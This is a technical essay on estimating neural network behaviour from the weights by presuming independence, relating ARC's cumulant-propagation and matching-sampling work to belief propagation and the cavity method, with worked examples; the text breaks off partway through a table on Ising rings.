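# When independence assumptions fail in estimates of neural network behaviour

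## Estimating what a network does by presuming independence

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions, with a simple nonlinear operation after each layer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training fixes them. Once trained, the network has a definite average output over a given range of inputs, and a definite probability that its output has some particular property. Both are hard to calculate because there are usually far too many inputs to try them all, so people ordinarily run the network on a random sample and take the average. A small group of researchers, chiefly at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the safety of advanced AI, is looking for a way to estimate these numbers from the weights instead. They treat quantities inside the network as independent of one another unless they have a reason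 not to.

Physicists and computer scientists have long used closely related reasoning, known as the cavity method and belief propagation, and they know a good deal about when it fails. They have also applied it to neural networks, but little published work connects its known failures to the estimates ARC is seeking.

The average here is over inputs, for one network with known weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, distinguish it from an average over random weights, which is what most theory of random networks studies. Physicists call an average with the weights fixed "quenched" and an average over both inputs and weights "annealed".

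### Why sampling struggles with rare outputs

Averaging a network's output over N random inputs estimates its mean with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. This holds for any network, however complicated, which is why sampling is so hard to improve on. But sampling does poorly when the output is a rare event. If the event has a small probability p, the variance is about p, so the expected squared error is about p/N. Guessing zero without running the network has a squared error of p². Wu and colleagues point out that sampling therefore does worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/N.

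The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose that a second program, a catastrophe detector, reads the network's output and raises an alarm only when three conditions hold together. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the two programs shows that the conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸ for the alarm. Sampling the alarm directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. This saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

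### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) named this way of reasoning. When we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product, E[XY], as E[X]E[Y]. This estimate is a default, which we should replace if we find a relation between X and Y.

Their leading example is the count of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/ln²N such pairs. The same reasoning gives the same count for pairs x and x + 1, which is clearly wrong because one of the two is always even. For x and x + 2, parity raises the estimate instead, because x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd. All the known corrections together raise the twin prime estimate by about 30%.

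Estimates of this kind carry two sorts of uncertainty. One is chance, as with the number of heads in a hundred coin tosses. The other is the possibility that somebody has overlooked a relation, which the calculated probabilities do not include. An estimate of 100% can therefore be wrong. An estimate can also miss the tail even when it describes typical behaviour correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider fifteen balls that start at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table. If the balls are independent, the excess on the left shrinks exponentially. At late times the real excess shrinks far more slowly, roughly as 1/t¹⁵. This is because there is a small chance that all fifteen balls set off almost parallel to the dividing line and never cross it.

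The 2022 paper describes a *heuristic estimator*, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a formally specified quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it has a valid proof, a heuristic estimator must return a number even with no arguments, and revise it as arguments arrive. The estimate for X + Y should be the sum of the estimates for X and Y. A proof that a quantity cannot be negative should rule out a negative estimate, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change the estimate. If no argument relates X and Y, the estimate for XY should be the product of their separate estimates. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all these properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed a further property, that an estimator should not be able to easily predict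 its own errors.

They did not require every new argument to improve the estimate, since no estimator could manage that. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to expect one value over the other. The estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed, and for certain infinite sums can make the estimate rise and fall forever.

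### Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation

The paper's best attempt at a general method works on arithmetic circuits, which are lists of additions and multiplications applied to some inputs. Christiano and colleagues work through a circuit that contains the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying this product by z₂² makes a circuit for which three versions of the algorithm give different estimates. The new circuit computes a = z₁ + z₂, b = 1 + z₂, p = ab and r = z₂z₂, and outputs pr. Its true mean is 3, because when the brackets are multiplied out, every term averages to zero except z₂⁴, which averages to 3.

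*Mean propagation* keeps only an estimate of the mean for each step of the circuit. It adds the means at an addition and multiplies them at a multiplication, so a gets 0, b gets 1 and p gets 0. The method treats every covariance as zero, including that of z₂ with itself, so r also gets 0, although z₂² averages 1. The estimate for the output is 0.

*Covariance propagation* also keeps the variance of each step and the covariance of each pair. The mean of a product is exactly the product of the means plus the covariance. Since a and b both contain z₂, their covariance is 1, and p now gets its correct mean of 1. So does r. The output needs the covariance of p with r, which depends on how p, z₂ and z₂ vary as a threesome, and the method has no record of that. It presumes that any three quantities are jointly Gaussian, which gives the rule

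Cov(xy, w) = Cov(x, w)E[y] + Cov(y, w)E[x].

Here both terms contain the mean of z₂, which is 0, so the covariance of p and r comes out as 0 and the estimate for the output is 1.

*Cumulant propagation* carries the bookkeeping to higher orders. Cumulants measure the joint dependence of several variables. The first is the mean and the second is the covariance. The third is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting everything that the means and covariances account for:

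κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Higher orders follow the same pattern, and for Gaussian variables all cumulants of third order and above are zero. The user chooses a maximum order, and the algorithm treats every cumulant above it as zero. In the circuit, the missing third-order cumulant is κ(p, z₂, z₂), which equals 2 Cov(a, z₂) Cov(b, z₂) = 2. Including it makes the covariance of p and r equal to 2, so the estimate becomes 1 + 2 = 3, which is the true value.

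| Method | Keeps | Sets to zero | Estimate (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation | means | covariances and all higher cumulants | 0 |
| Covariance propagation | means, variances, covariances | cumulants from the third order up | 1 |
| Cumulant propagation, order 3 | cumulants up to the third order | cumulants from the fourth order up | 3 |

In all of these methods, multiplications introduce error but additions don't. A cumulant that involves the product xy depends on a cumulant one order higher that involves x and y separately. At the highest order kept, the algorithm doesn't have that higher cumulant, so it uses zero instead. Similarly, in a neural network, multiplying by a weight matrix is linear and carries cumulants forward exactly, while the nonlinear operation that follows requires an approximation. AIcrowd's *Problem setup*, a guide to a contest on this estimation problem,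 explains that correlations build up across the layers of a deep network until the assumption behind mean propagation no longer holds. For very wide networks with random weights, higher-order cumulant propagation provably does better than sampling.

Higher orders take more computation, since a circuit with m steps has about m² covariances and about m³ third-order cumulants. A variant that takes less computation keeps only the cumulants on a list supplied to it and sets all others to zero. Such a list is the simplest example of an "argument" in the sense of the 2022 paper.

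### Limitations of the 2022 algorithm

The variant that needs less computation can return impossible values. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z both be 0.9. If the covariance of X and Z is not on the list, the algorithm sets it to zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, which is impossible because a square is never negative. Christiano and colleagues think zero is the wrong default here. The maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes the least beyond the known numbers, gives X and Z a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes +0.42. Raising every negative estimate to zero would be easier, but they reject that because it discards the information in the estimate and breaks the rule that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates.

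The repair is computationally practical for covariances, but they knew of none for higher orders that avoids an exponential slowdown. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100 and third and fifth cumulants of 0, and the algorithm does not keep the sixth. Setting the sixth to zero makes the average of (100X − X³)² thousands below zero, which is impossible for a square. Maximum entropy does not help in this case, because a distribution can be almost exactly Gaussian and still have the large fourth cumulant if X takes an enormous value with a tiny probability. As that probability shrinks, the sixth cumulant grows without limit.

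The same defect appears on circuits of true-or-false values, where the algorithm can return probabilities below 0 or above 1. It also appears on the permanent, a sum of products over all ways of picking one entry from each row and column of a matrix. There, a partial sum can be negative even when a short proof shows that the whole sum is not. There was also little evidence in 2022 that the algorithm was accurate. Christiano and colleagues wrote that keeping more cumulants improved their estimates in practice, but they reported no experiments. They also noted that it is easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation is worse than no estimate.

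### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC set itself a target that is easier to test than a list of desirable properties. The *matching sampling principle* is its conjecture that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computing cost. Let M be a network with weights θ, let x be the random part of its input, and let c be the rest, which ARC calls the context. The conjecture is that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ a piece of *advice* π no longer than about the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε

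E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

with G taking no more time than a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² samples. The context is there to close a loophole. In a first version without it, the advice could simply have stated the answer. Advice that cannot depend on c has to be of use for many questions at once.

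The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a word that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not formally defined. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a network reads n bits, a crude argument suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would answer 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to think that the other inputs resemble the hundred it checked. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's view, applies the same rule to the network's parts, so a mechanistic estimator can't assume that a correlation between two neurons on a hundred samples holds on other inputs. The posts differ slightly on randomness, as *Competing with sampling* suggests as a rough test that mechanistic methods avoid random sampling, while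 *A Mike's-Eye View* allows a random choice of which inputs to check.

Advice is extra information about the network's structure. For random bits, mean propagation estimates that the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" is true with probability 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, and the advice that x₂ occurs twice corrects the estimate. ARC also describes a circuit with 100 input bits, only ten of which affect the output. The circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits, and there is no explanation for that figure. The advice identifies the ten bits, and the estimator spends its time checking their settings.

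Advice is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, in which an explaining algorithm uses the training process to produce the advice in about the time that training takes. Wu and colleagues make the broader claim, which they call bold, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has the record of how training or selection produced the weights. If this is true, one could, for instance, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

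The inequality is easier to satisfy for rare outputs than it seems. If an output has probability p in every context, a guess of zero has a squared error of p², and the bound is about ε²p, so the guess passes whenever p is below about ε². *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outside introduction to the agenda, similarly notes that zero is already extremely accurate in absolute terms for very rare events. ARC's hopes for rare catastrophes therefore depend on the further expectation that a mechanistic method which matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

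### Errors that an argument repairs, and errors that none may reach

When an estimate that presumes independence is wrong, a further argument can often correct it. Parity does this for the estimate of how often x and x + 1 are both prime. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers is harder. Christiano and colleagues show that presuming independence predicts a few solutions with probability 1, but there are none. The estimate leaves out an algebraic identity that turns any one solution into infinitely many others, so solutions of different sizes are far from independent. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from smaller ones in this way, so without small solutions there can be no large ones. This argument takes substantial mathematics to find, but it revises the estimated probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

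If no short argument can be found for a circuit with n input bits, a long one still exists, since one can check all 2ⁿ inputs. Christiano and colleagues consider this a bad explanation, because all 2ⁿ checks coming out the same way is no less surprising than the circuit's behaviour. ARC believes that whenever a heuristic estimate fails, some more sophisticated argument explains the failure. This belief is close to what mathematicians call the no-coincidence principle. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) treats it as one of two separate bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that explanations for neural networks are not much harder to find than the networks themselves.

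Cryptography gives a reason for the lower figure. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals anything beyond what the program does on each input. If someone had scrambled a network's weights in this way, they might well have a short account of its structure, but nobody else could recover that account from the finished network. The 2026 overview written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that standard analysis would then be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training. According to the same overview, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

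## Belief propagation, the cavity method and what they assume

An estimate that assumes independence needs advice only where the assumption fails, so it would help to know in advance where that happens. Physicists and computer scientists have worked out much of this for belief propagation (BP), a closely related method. Researchers in three fields found the BP equations independently. Physicists call them the Bethe–Peierls approximation, artificial intelligence researchers call them belief propagation, and information theorists call them the sum-product algorithm.

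### Factor graphs and messages

BP applies to any probability distribution that is a product of local pieces. Take N variables, each with a finite number of possible values, and a list of interactions, each involving some of the variables. Interaction a gives a non-negative number wₐ to every setting of its own variables, x_∂a. The probability of a complete setting x is

μ(x) = (1/Z) ∏ₐ wₐ(x_∂a), where Z = Σₓ ∏ₐ wₐ(x_∂a).

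Z is the total weight of all the settings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If each wₐ is 1 when some constraint holds and 0 when it doesn't, Z counts the settings that satisfy every constraint. For N two-valued variables the sum has 2ᴺ terms, so nobody computes it directly unless N is small. (The numbers wₐ are not the weights of a neural network, which come in later.)

A *factor graph* is a drawing of this product. It has a circle for each variable and a square for each interaction, and a line joins the two when the interaction involves the variable. BP attaches two small probability distributions, called messages, to every line. The message m_i→a stands for the distribution that x_i would have if interaction a were absent. The message m̂_a→i stands for the distribution that x_i would have if a were the only interaction on it. Braunstein and Semerijan (2022), in *The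 cavity method*, give the two equations that connect them:

m_i→a(x_i) ∝ ∏_b m̂_b→i(x_i), over all interactions b on variable i except a;

m̂_a→i(x_i) ∝ Σ wₐ(x_∂a) ∏_j m_j→a(x_j), over all variables j of interaction a except i.

The sum in the second equation runs over all values of those other variables, and ∝ means one rescales the result to add up to 1. Multiplying all the messages that arrive at a variable and rescaling again gives the variable's estimated distribution, its *marginal*.

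The cavity method leads to the same equations as belief propagation. The method is to imagine removing one variable or interaction, work out how the rest of the system behaves without it, and then put it back. Physicists introduced the method in 1986 for a model magnet in which every atom interacts weakly with every other.

### A chain of three variables

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 0 or 1. An interaction f on x₁ alone equals 3 if x₁ = 1 and 1 if x₁ = 0. An interaction g equals 2 if x₁ and x₂ agree and 1 if they differ. An interaction h equals 3 if x₂ and x₃ agree and 1 if they differ.

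We start at the left, where the message from x₁ to g assigns probability 3/4 to the value 1. For x₂ = 1, the second BP equation gives 2 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 7/4, and for x₂ = 0 it gives 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 5/4. After rescaling, the message from g to x₂ assigns probability 7/12 to the value 1. The same calculation at h gives x₃ = 1 a probability of 13/24.

The messages from the right start at x₃. Only the interaction h involves x₃, so the first equation has nothing to multiply. An empty product counts as 1, so after normalisation the message from x₃ to h is 1/2 for each value. Passing it through h gives 3/2 + 1/2 = 2 for either value of x₂, so the message from h to x₂ is also uniform and does not affect the marginal of x₂. The probability that x₂ = 1 is therefore 7/12. Listing all eight settings confirms these numbers. Their weights sum to 48, with 28 from settings where x₂ = 1 and 26 from settings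 where x₃ = 1.

BP is exact whenever the factor graph is a tree, meaning that it has no loops. This is a standard theorem with a short proof. Removing a variable i from a tree leaves branches that have no variables in common. So once x_i has a definite value, the total weight of the whole system is the product of the totals of the branches. Write Tₐ(x_i) for the total weight of the branch that begins with interaction a. Every further variable j on that branch again separates what lies behind it into branches with nothing in common, so

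Tₐ(x_i) = Σ wₐ(x_∂a) ∏_j ∏_b T_b(x_j),

with j running over the other variables of a, and b over the other interactions on j. These are the two BP equations combined, before any rescaling. One can calculate every message by working inward from the ends of the tree and then back out. For a chain of N variables this takes a number of small sums proportional to N.

The messages also give a value for Z. The *Bethe estimate* is

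ln Z ≈ Σ_i ln Z_i + Σₐ ln Zₐ − Σ_(i,a) ln Z_ia,

where Z_i is the sum over x_i of the product of all messages arriving at i, Zₐ is the sum of wₐ times all messages arriving at a, and Z_ia is the sum over x_i of the product of the two messages on the line between i and a. The first two terms count every line twice, and the third takes one copy away. In the chain, the three variables contribute 1/2, 1/2 and 1, the three interactions contribute 2, 3/2 and 2, and each of the five lines contributes 1/2. The estimate is (1/4 × 6) ÷ (1/32) = 48, which is exact, as it is on every tree. On a graph with loops it is only an approximation.

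### The condition for success

One can run BP on a graph with loops by starting from arbitrary messages and repeating the two equations until the messages stop changing, though they may never do so. This often works, and the cavity method explains why. Suppose each interaction picks its variables at random, and the number of interactions per variable stays the same as the graph grows. Then the part of the graph within any fixed distance of a typical variable is almost certainly a tree. The graph still has loops, but most of them are very long.

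Braunstein and Semerijan state what has to be true for BP to work on such a graph. Delete interaction a, and let μ⁽ᵃ⁾ be the distribution that remains. The variables that a used to connect should now be independent:

μ⁽ᵃ⁾(x_∂a) = ∏_i μ⁽ᵃ⁾(x_i), over the variables i of interaction a.

This independence has to hold for every interaction, and also after deleting the other interactions on one of its variables, because the definition of m̂_a→i leaves those out. On a tree the independence is exact. On a large random graph it holds approximately if the loops are long and correlations die out quickly along them. Physicists call such a system *replica symmetric*. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For Gaussian variables on a graph with loops, for example, BP can converge to the right means even though its variances are generally wrong.

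This assumption is weaker than full independence of x₁ and x₂. In the chain, x₁ and x₂ are both 1 with probability 1/2, whereas multiplying their separate probabilities gives 3/4 × 7/12 = 7/16. BP gets the correct 1/2 because it treats them as independent only in the absence of g, then multiplies by g's values. Variables that interact can depend on each other to any degree, and BP goes wrong only if they would still be dependent without the factor that joins them.

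### A neural network as a factor graph

A feedforward network with fixed weights already has the form of a product. Let x_i be the output of unit i, and suppose the unit computes x_i = φ(Σ_j W_ij x_j), where φ is the nonlinear operation and j runs over the units of the previous layer. If the network's inputs are random and independent, the joint distribution of all the values in the network is

p(x) = ∏_j p(x_j) × ∏_i 1[x_i = φ(Σ_j W_ij x_j)],

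where the first product runs over the inputs and the second over all later units. The bracket 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For continuous values, a Dirac delta (an infinitely narrow spike with a total of 1) takes its place, and integrals replace sums.

This translation is standard. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) writes the distribution as a product over layers, and *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta, 2018) writes it as a product over single units. In the factor graph, each unit has a variable for its value and an interaction that connects its output to all of its inputs. Since p is already a probability distribution, Z = 1.

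Lucibello, Pittorino and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation*, build a larger graph of this kind to train networks. In their graph, the network's weights are also unknown variables, and every training example adds its own copy of all the units. They describe this graph as "extremely loopy". Fixing the weights makes the graph smaller but doesn't remove the loops. In a fully connected network, any two units in a layer have the same inputs, so a loop runs from one unit through a shared input to the other and back through another shared input.

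### With no condition on the output, BP is a forward pass

BP becomes very simple when the output is unconstrained, as in ARC's problem. The derivation below uses only the two BP equations and holds for every feedforward network, with or without loops.

The output of a unit in the last layer takes part in only one interaction, the unit's own, so the message from the output back to that interaction is an empty product, which is 1 for every value. Starting the messages at 1 is a textbook rule. *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) applies it to nodes without children, and *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011) also uses the value 1 wherever there is no evidence.

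Next, take any unit i whose output gives this constant message to the unit's own interaction a. The message from a back to one of the unit's inputs, k, is

m̂_a→k(x_k) ∝ Σ ∏_j m_j→a(x_j) × Σ_{x_i} 1[x_i = φ(Σ_j W_ij x_j)],

where the outer sum and its product run over the inputs other than k. Whatever the inputs are, exactly one value of x_i satisfies the equation in the bracket, so the inner sum is 1. What remains is a sum of probabilities, which is also 1. The message is therefore the same for every value of x_k.

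In the previous layer, the message from x_k to the interaction of its own unit is the product of the messages from all the later units that use x_k, which are all constant. The argument for unit i therefore applies to unit k, and we can repeat it back to the inputs, so every message from a later layer to an earlier one is uniform.

That leaves the forward messages. By the first BP equation, the message from x_k to any later unit is the message from k's own interaction multiplied by constants. It is therefore the same for all later units, and it equals the estimated marginal of x_k, which we can call q_k. The second equation then becomes

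q_i(x_i) = Σ 1[x_i = φ(Σ_j W_ij x_j)] ∏_j q_j(x_j), summed over all values of the inputs.

This is the distribution that unit i's output would have if its inputs were independent with marginals q_j. BP therefore passes marginals forward one layer at a time. Shekhovtsov and colleagues derive the same update differently, by replacing each layer's distribution with a product of marginals.

For true-or-false units, a marginal is a single number, the mean, so BP is exactly mean propagation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a circuit in which two "and" gates share an input and feed an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Treating every gate as independent gives each "and" gate a probability of 3/8 and the output a probability of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. The true probability is 2/8. By the derivation above, BP on the circuit's factor graph also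 returns 30/64.

On arithmetic circuits, mean propagation and BP agree on the means as long as every gate combines two different quantities, but they differ on squares. In the earlier circuit with a true mean of 3, mean propagation gives z₂² a mean of 0, whereas BP treats the square as a function of one variable and gets the correct mean of 1. BP's estimate for the output is still wrong because it treats z₁ + z₂ and 1 + z₂ as independent, which gives both their product and the output a mean of 0.

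In a network with a nonlinear φ, the mean of a unit's output depends on how much its input varies, so a forward pass has to track more than means. Shekhovtsov and colleagues propagate a mean and a variance for each unit. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) does the same, and also treats the units' values as independent and Gaussian. For the same reason, the first-order version of the algorithm that Wu and colleagues developed for random networks keeps the sum of the variances along with the means.

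Putting mean inputs into an ordinary network is cruder than any of these. Shekhovtsov and colleagues consider a unit that should detect two parts of an object together, such as a car's wheel and its roof. If each part is independently present with probability 0.5, both are present with probability 0.25. The unit's average output is 0.26, but its output for the average input is 0.05.

The derivation has two further consequences. First, BP has only one solution here and a single forward pass finds it, so BP always converges, but this doesn't show that the solution is accurate. The Bethe estimate of Z doesn't indicate accuracy either, because all its terms are 1 and it therefore always equals exactly 1. Second, BP succeeds only if the inputs of every unit are independent of one another. BP's usual advantage is that it removes an interaction's own influence before calculating with it, but with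 uniform backward messages there is no such influence to remove, so the cavity assumption is the same as the presumption of independence.

The match covers only marginals, because BP's messages carry no covariances or higher cumulants. A theorem about when BP fails therefore applies directly to the first-order method but only by analogy to the higher-order ones.

### Fixing the output changes the problem

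Suppose we require the output to have a certain value or exceed some threshold. This adds one interaction to the factor graph, equal to 1 if the output meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. The message from the output back to the last unit is no longer uniform, so the messages to earlier layers aren't either, and these change the forward messages.

In the chain of three variables, for example, fixing x₃ = 0 makes the message from h to x₂ favour 0 by three to one. Combining this message with the one from the left gives new probabilities for x₂, and another step gives new probabilities for x₁.

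| | x₃ free | x₃ fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that x₁ = 1 | 3/4 | 15/22 |
| Probability that x₂ = 1 | 7/12 | 7/22 |
| Total weight Z | 48 | 22 |

These numbers describe either the output when the inputs are random or the inputs when the output is known. Christiano and colleagues draw the same distinction for models of cause and effect. Forward reasoning applies the known rules step by step, while backward reasoning also needs Bayes' rule to infer what probably led to a result. They expect realistic reasoning to need both, but they concentrate on forward reasoning, which they think is simpler. Pearl's original version of BP has separate symbols for the two directions. As *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (2013) explains, the belief about a variable is the product of a term from its parents and a term from its children. If we don't condition on the output, the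 term from the children is constant.

The same distinction applies to generative models. Gabrié (2019), in *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks*, describes models that draw a random vector from a simple distribution, often with independent entries, and pass it through a deep network. Generating an image takes one forward pass, but working out which random vectors could have produced a given image is generally much harder.

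Z connects the two questions. In a network, Z with the output fixed is the probability that a random input produces that output. In the chain, the ratio 22/48 = 11/24 is the probability that x₃ = 0, which matches the result from the forward messages. The two calculations always agree on a tree but may disagree on a graph with loops.

Suppose y is true when two copies of a fair random bit are both 1. The true probability of y is 1/2, but a forward pass treats the copies as independent and gives 1/4. Fixing y as true and solving the BP equations in both directions gives the correct Bethe estimate of 1/2. Fixing y as false gives about 0.81, although the true probability is also 1/2, so the two Bethe estimates add up to about 1.31 instead of 1. A Bethe estimate with the output fixed is therefore not equivalent to the forward estimate, and evidence about the accuracy of one does not carry over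 to the other.

With the output fixed, BP can also have several solutions or fail to converge. Knoll (2022), in *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation*, computed all the solutions for a range of graphs of two-valued variables and found that their accuracy varied widely. He also disproved the common conjecture that the solution with the largest Bethe estimate of Z always gives the most accurate marginals.

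Training a network is also a problem with fixed outputs, since the correct answers are known and the weights are not. Lucibello and colleagues found that plain BP often failed to converge when used for training. It also tended towards a solution that treated all the hidden units in a layer alike, because the units are interchangeable, and this prevented learning. They avoided this by using slightly different starting assumptions for different weights, and they damped the updates to help convergence. With these changes, they trained networks about as well as the standard method does, without waiting for the messages to converge. They do not claim that their marginals are exact, even for very large networks.

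A physics problem comes closer to a network with fixed weights. Jankola, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Takeover in Majority Dynamics*, study a large random graph in which every node holds +1 or −1 and repeatedly adopts the majority value of its neighbours. Each time step works like a network layer, with the sign of a sum as the nonlinear operation. They require every node to hold +1 after a few steps and ask which starting states lead there. To keep the factor graph close to a tree, they treat each node's whole history as one variable. If each node has at least four neighbours, they find starting states in which +1 is in the minority and still takes over. For smaller starting minorities, however, the suitable starting states split into separate clusters and the simple cavity method stops being reliable. The requirement on the final state creates these clusters, because without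 it every starting state would be allowed.

### One network or an average over many

These problems can have two levels of randomness. The variables are random for a given set of interactions, and the interactions may themselves be drawn at random, as a network's weights are before training. Physicists usually want to know the behaviour of a typical draw, so they calculate the *quenched* average, E[ln Z], where E is an average over draws. The *annealed* average, ln E[Z], is often much easier to calculate, but rare draws can dominate it. Suppose one draw in 1,024 has Z = 2²⁰, about a million, and all the others have Z = 1. The average of Z is then about 1,025, which is not close to the value of Z for any draw. The average of ln Z is about 0.01, close to the typical value of 0.

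For ARC's problem the difference matters even without rare draws. Wu and colleagues study networks with a linear last layer and independent Gaussian weights of mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the width. Averaging the output over both weights and inputs gives exactly 0, because positive and negative weights in the last layer are equally likely. But the average over inputs alone differs from network to network. For a single hidden layer with the ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a short calculation gives a variance of 2/π between networks, or about 0.64. Guessing the annealed value of 0 therefore has an expected squared error of 0.64, and averaging the network's outputs on three random inputs already has a smaller error. A forward pass of marginals uses the actual weights and gives the exact average in this case, because every hidden unit applies the ReLU to a weighted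 sum of independent Gaussian inputs.

Wu and colleagues average over networks only to measure how large their algorithm's errors are. The physics method that corresponds to an estimate about a single network is BP on one particular graph. The cavity method also has a version for typical random graphs, which tracks the distribution of messages across all the lines of a graph instead of the individual messages. This version predicts how well an estimate will do on most networks drawn from a given random distribution. A trained network is not a typical draw from any simple distribution, so the prediction may not hold for it.

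In both versions, the independence condition can fail in three known ways. First, a short loop may still connect an interaction's variables after the interaction is deleted, making them dependent through a nearby variable they share. Second, the loops may all be long, but correlations may not decay along them. Third, the distribution may split into many separate clusters, which physicists call replica symmetry breaking (RSB). Distant variables are then correlated because they all depend on which cluster the system is in.

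## Short loops: inputs used more than once

The simplest way to break the independence that BP needs is to let two units read the same input and then combine their outputs. The circuit used earlier to illustrate advice does this. If we relabel its shared bit x₁, its units are a = (x₁ and x₂), b = (x₁ and x₃) and c = (a and b). For fair bits, a forward pass of marginals estimates the probability that c is 1 as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the correct value is 1/8.

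The factor graph of this circuit has one loop, which runs from x₁ through a to c and back through b. Without c there would be no loop, and BP would give correct results for both a and b. Sharing an input therefore causes no error until the two paths meet again. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (Bouttier, Jardri and Denève, 2024) describes the effect of loops as double counting, in which the same information reaches a variable several times and BP treats it as new evidence. In a forward pass no message travels all the way around the loop, but at c BP still treats x₁ as two independent coin tosses.

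Covariance propagation repairs this estimate. Its rule for products gives

Cov(x₁, b) = Var(x₁)E[x₃] = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8,

Cov(a, b) = Cov(x₁, b)E[x₂] = 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16,

and adding this covariance to the first estimate of 1/16 gives the correct 1/8. Conditioning on x₁ also works. If x₁ is false, c is false. If x₁ is true, a equals x₂ and b equals x₃, which really are independent, so c is true with probability 1/4. Averaging the two cases gives 1/8.

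The two repairs, covariance propagation and conditioning, can give different answers when more than two units share an input. For example, if x₁ is true with probability 1/10 and three units each compute the AND of x₁ and their own independent fair bit, all three are true with probability 1/10 × 1/8 = 0.0125. Assuming independence gives 0.000125. Covariance propagation gives 0.0035, because it leaves out the third-order cumulant, which is 0.009. Conditioning on x₁ is exact for any number of units and needs only two cases. But s shared bits need 2ˢ cases, so somebody has to know which few bits are worth conditioning on, which is the kind of information ARC calls advice.

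### How the error depends on the length of the loop

A ring of magnets shows how quickly the error shrinks as a loop gets longer. In the Ising model, physicists' standard model of a magnet, each variable is a *spin* s that equals +1 or −1. Each pair of neighbours contributes a factor exp(βJss′), where J sets the strength of the interaction and β is the inverse of the temperature. If J is positive, neighbours tend to agree, and if it is negative they tend to differ. Since ss′ is always +1 or −1,

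exp(βJss′) = cosh(βJ) (1 + t ss′), where t = tanh(βJ).

For n spins in a ring, Z is the sum over all settings of the product of n such factors. Multiplying out the brackets gives 2ⁿ terms. Any term that contains some spin an odd number of times cancels when we sum over that spin's two values. Only two terms survive: the 1 from every bracket, and the product of all n neighbouring pairs, in which every spin appears twice. Therefore

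Z = (2 cosh βJ)ⁿ (1 + tⁿ).

BP gives only the first factor. Uniform messages solve its equations on the ring. The numerator of the Bethe estimate then has a factor of 1/2 for each of the n spins and cosh βJ for each of the n interactions, and the denominator has 1/2 for each of the 2n lines, which gives (2 cosh βJ)ⁿ. The only error in Z is the missing tⁿ term, which comes from going once around the loop.

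BP also gets the correlation between neighbours wrong. It returns t, the effect of their direct link, but the true value is (t + tⁿ⁻¹)/(1 + tⁿ), because neighbours also influence each other through the rest of the loop.

| Ring | True Z ÷ BP's Z | Error in BP's Z | True correlation of neighbours | BP's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 spins, t = 0.5 | 1.125 | 11% too low | 0.667 | 0.5 |
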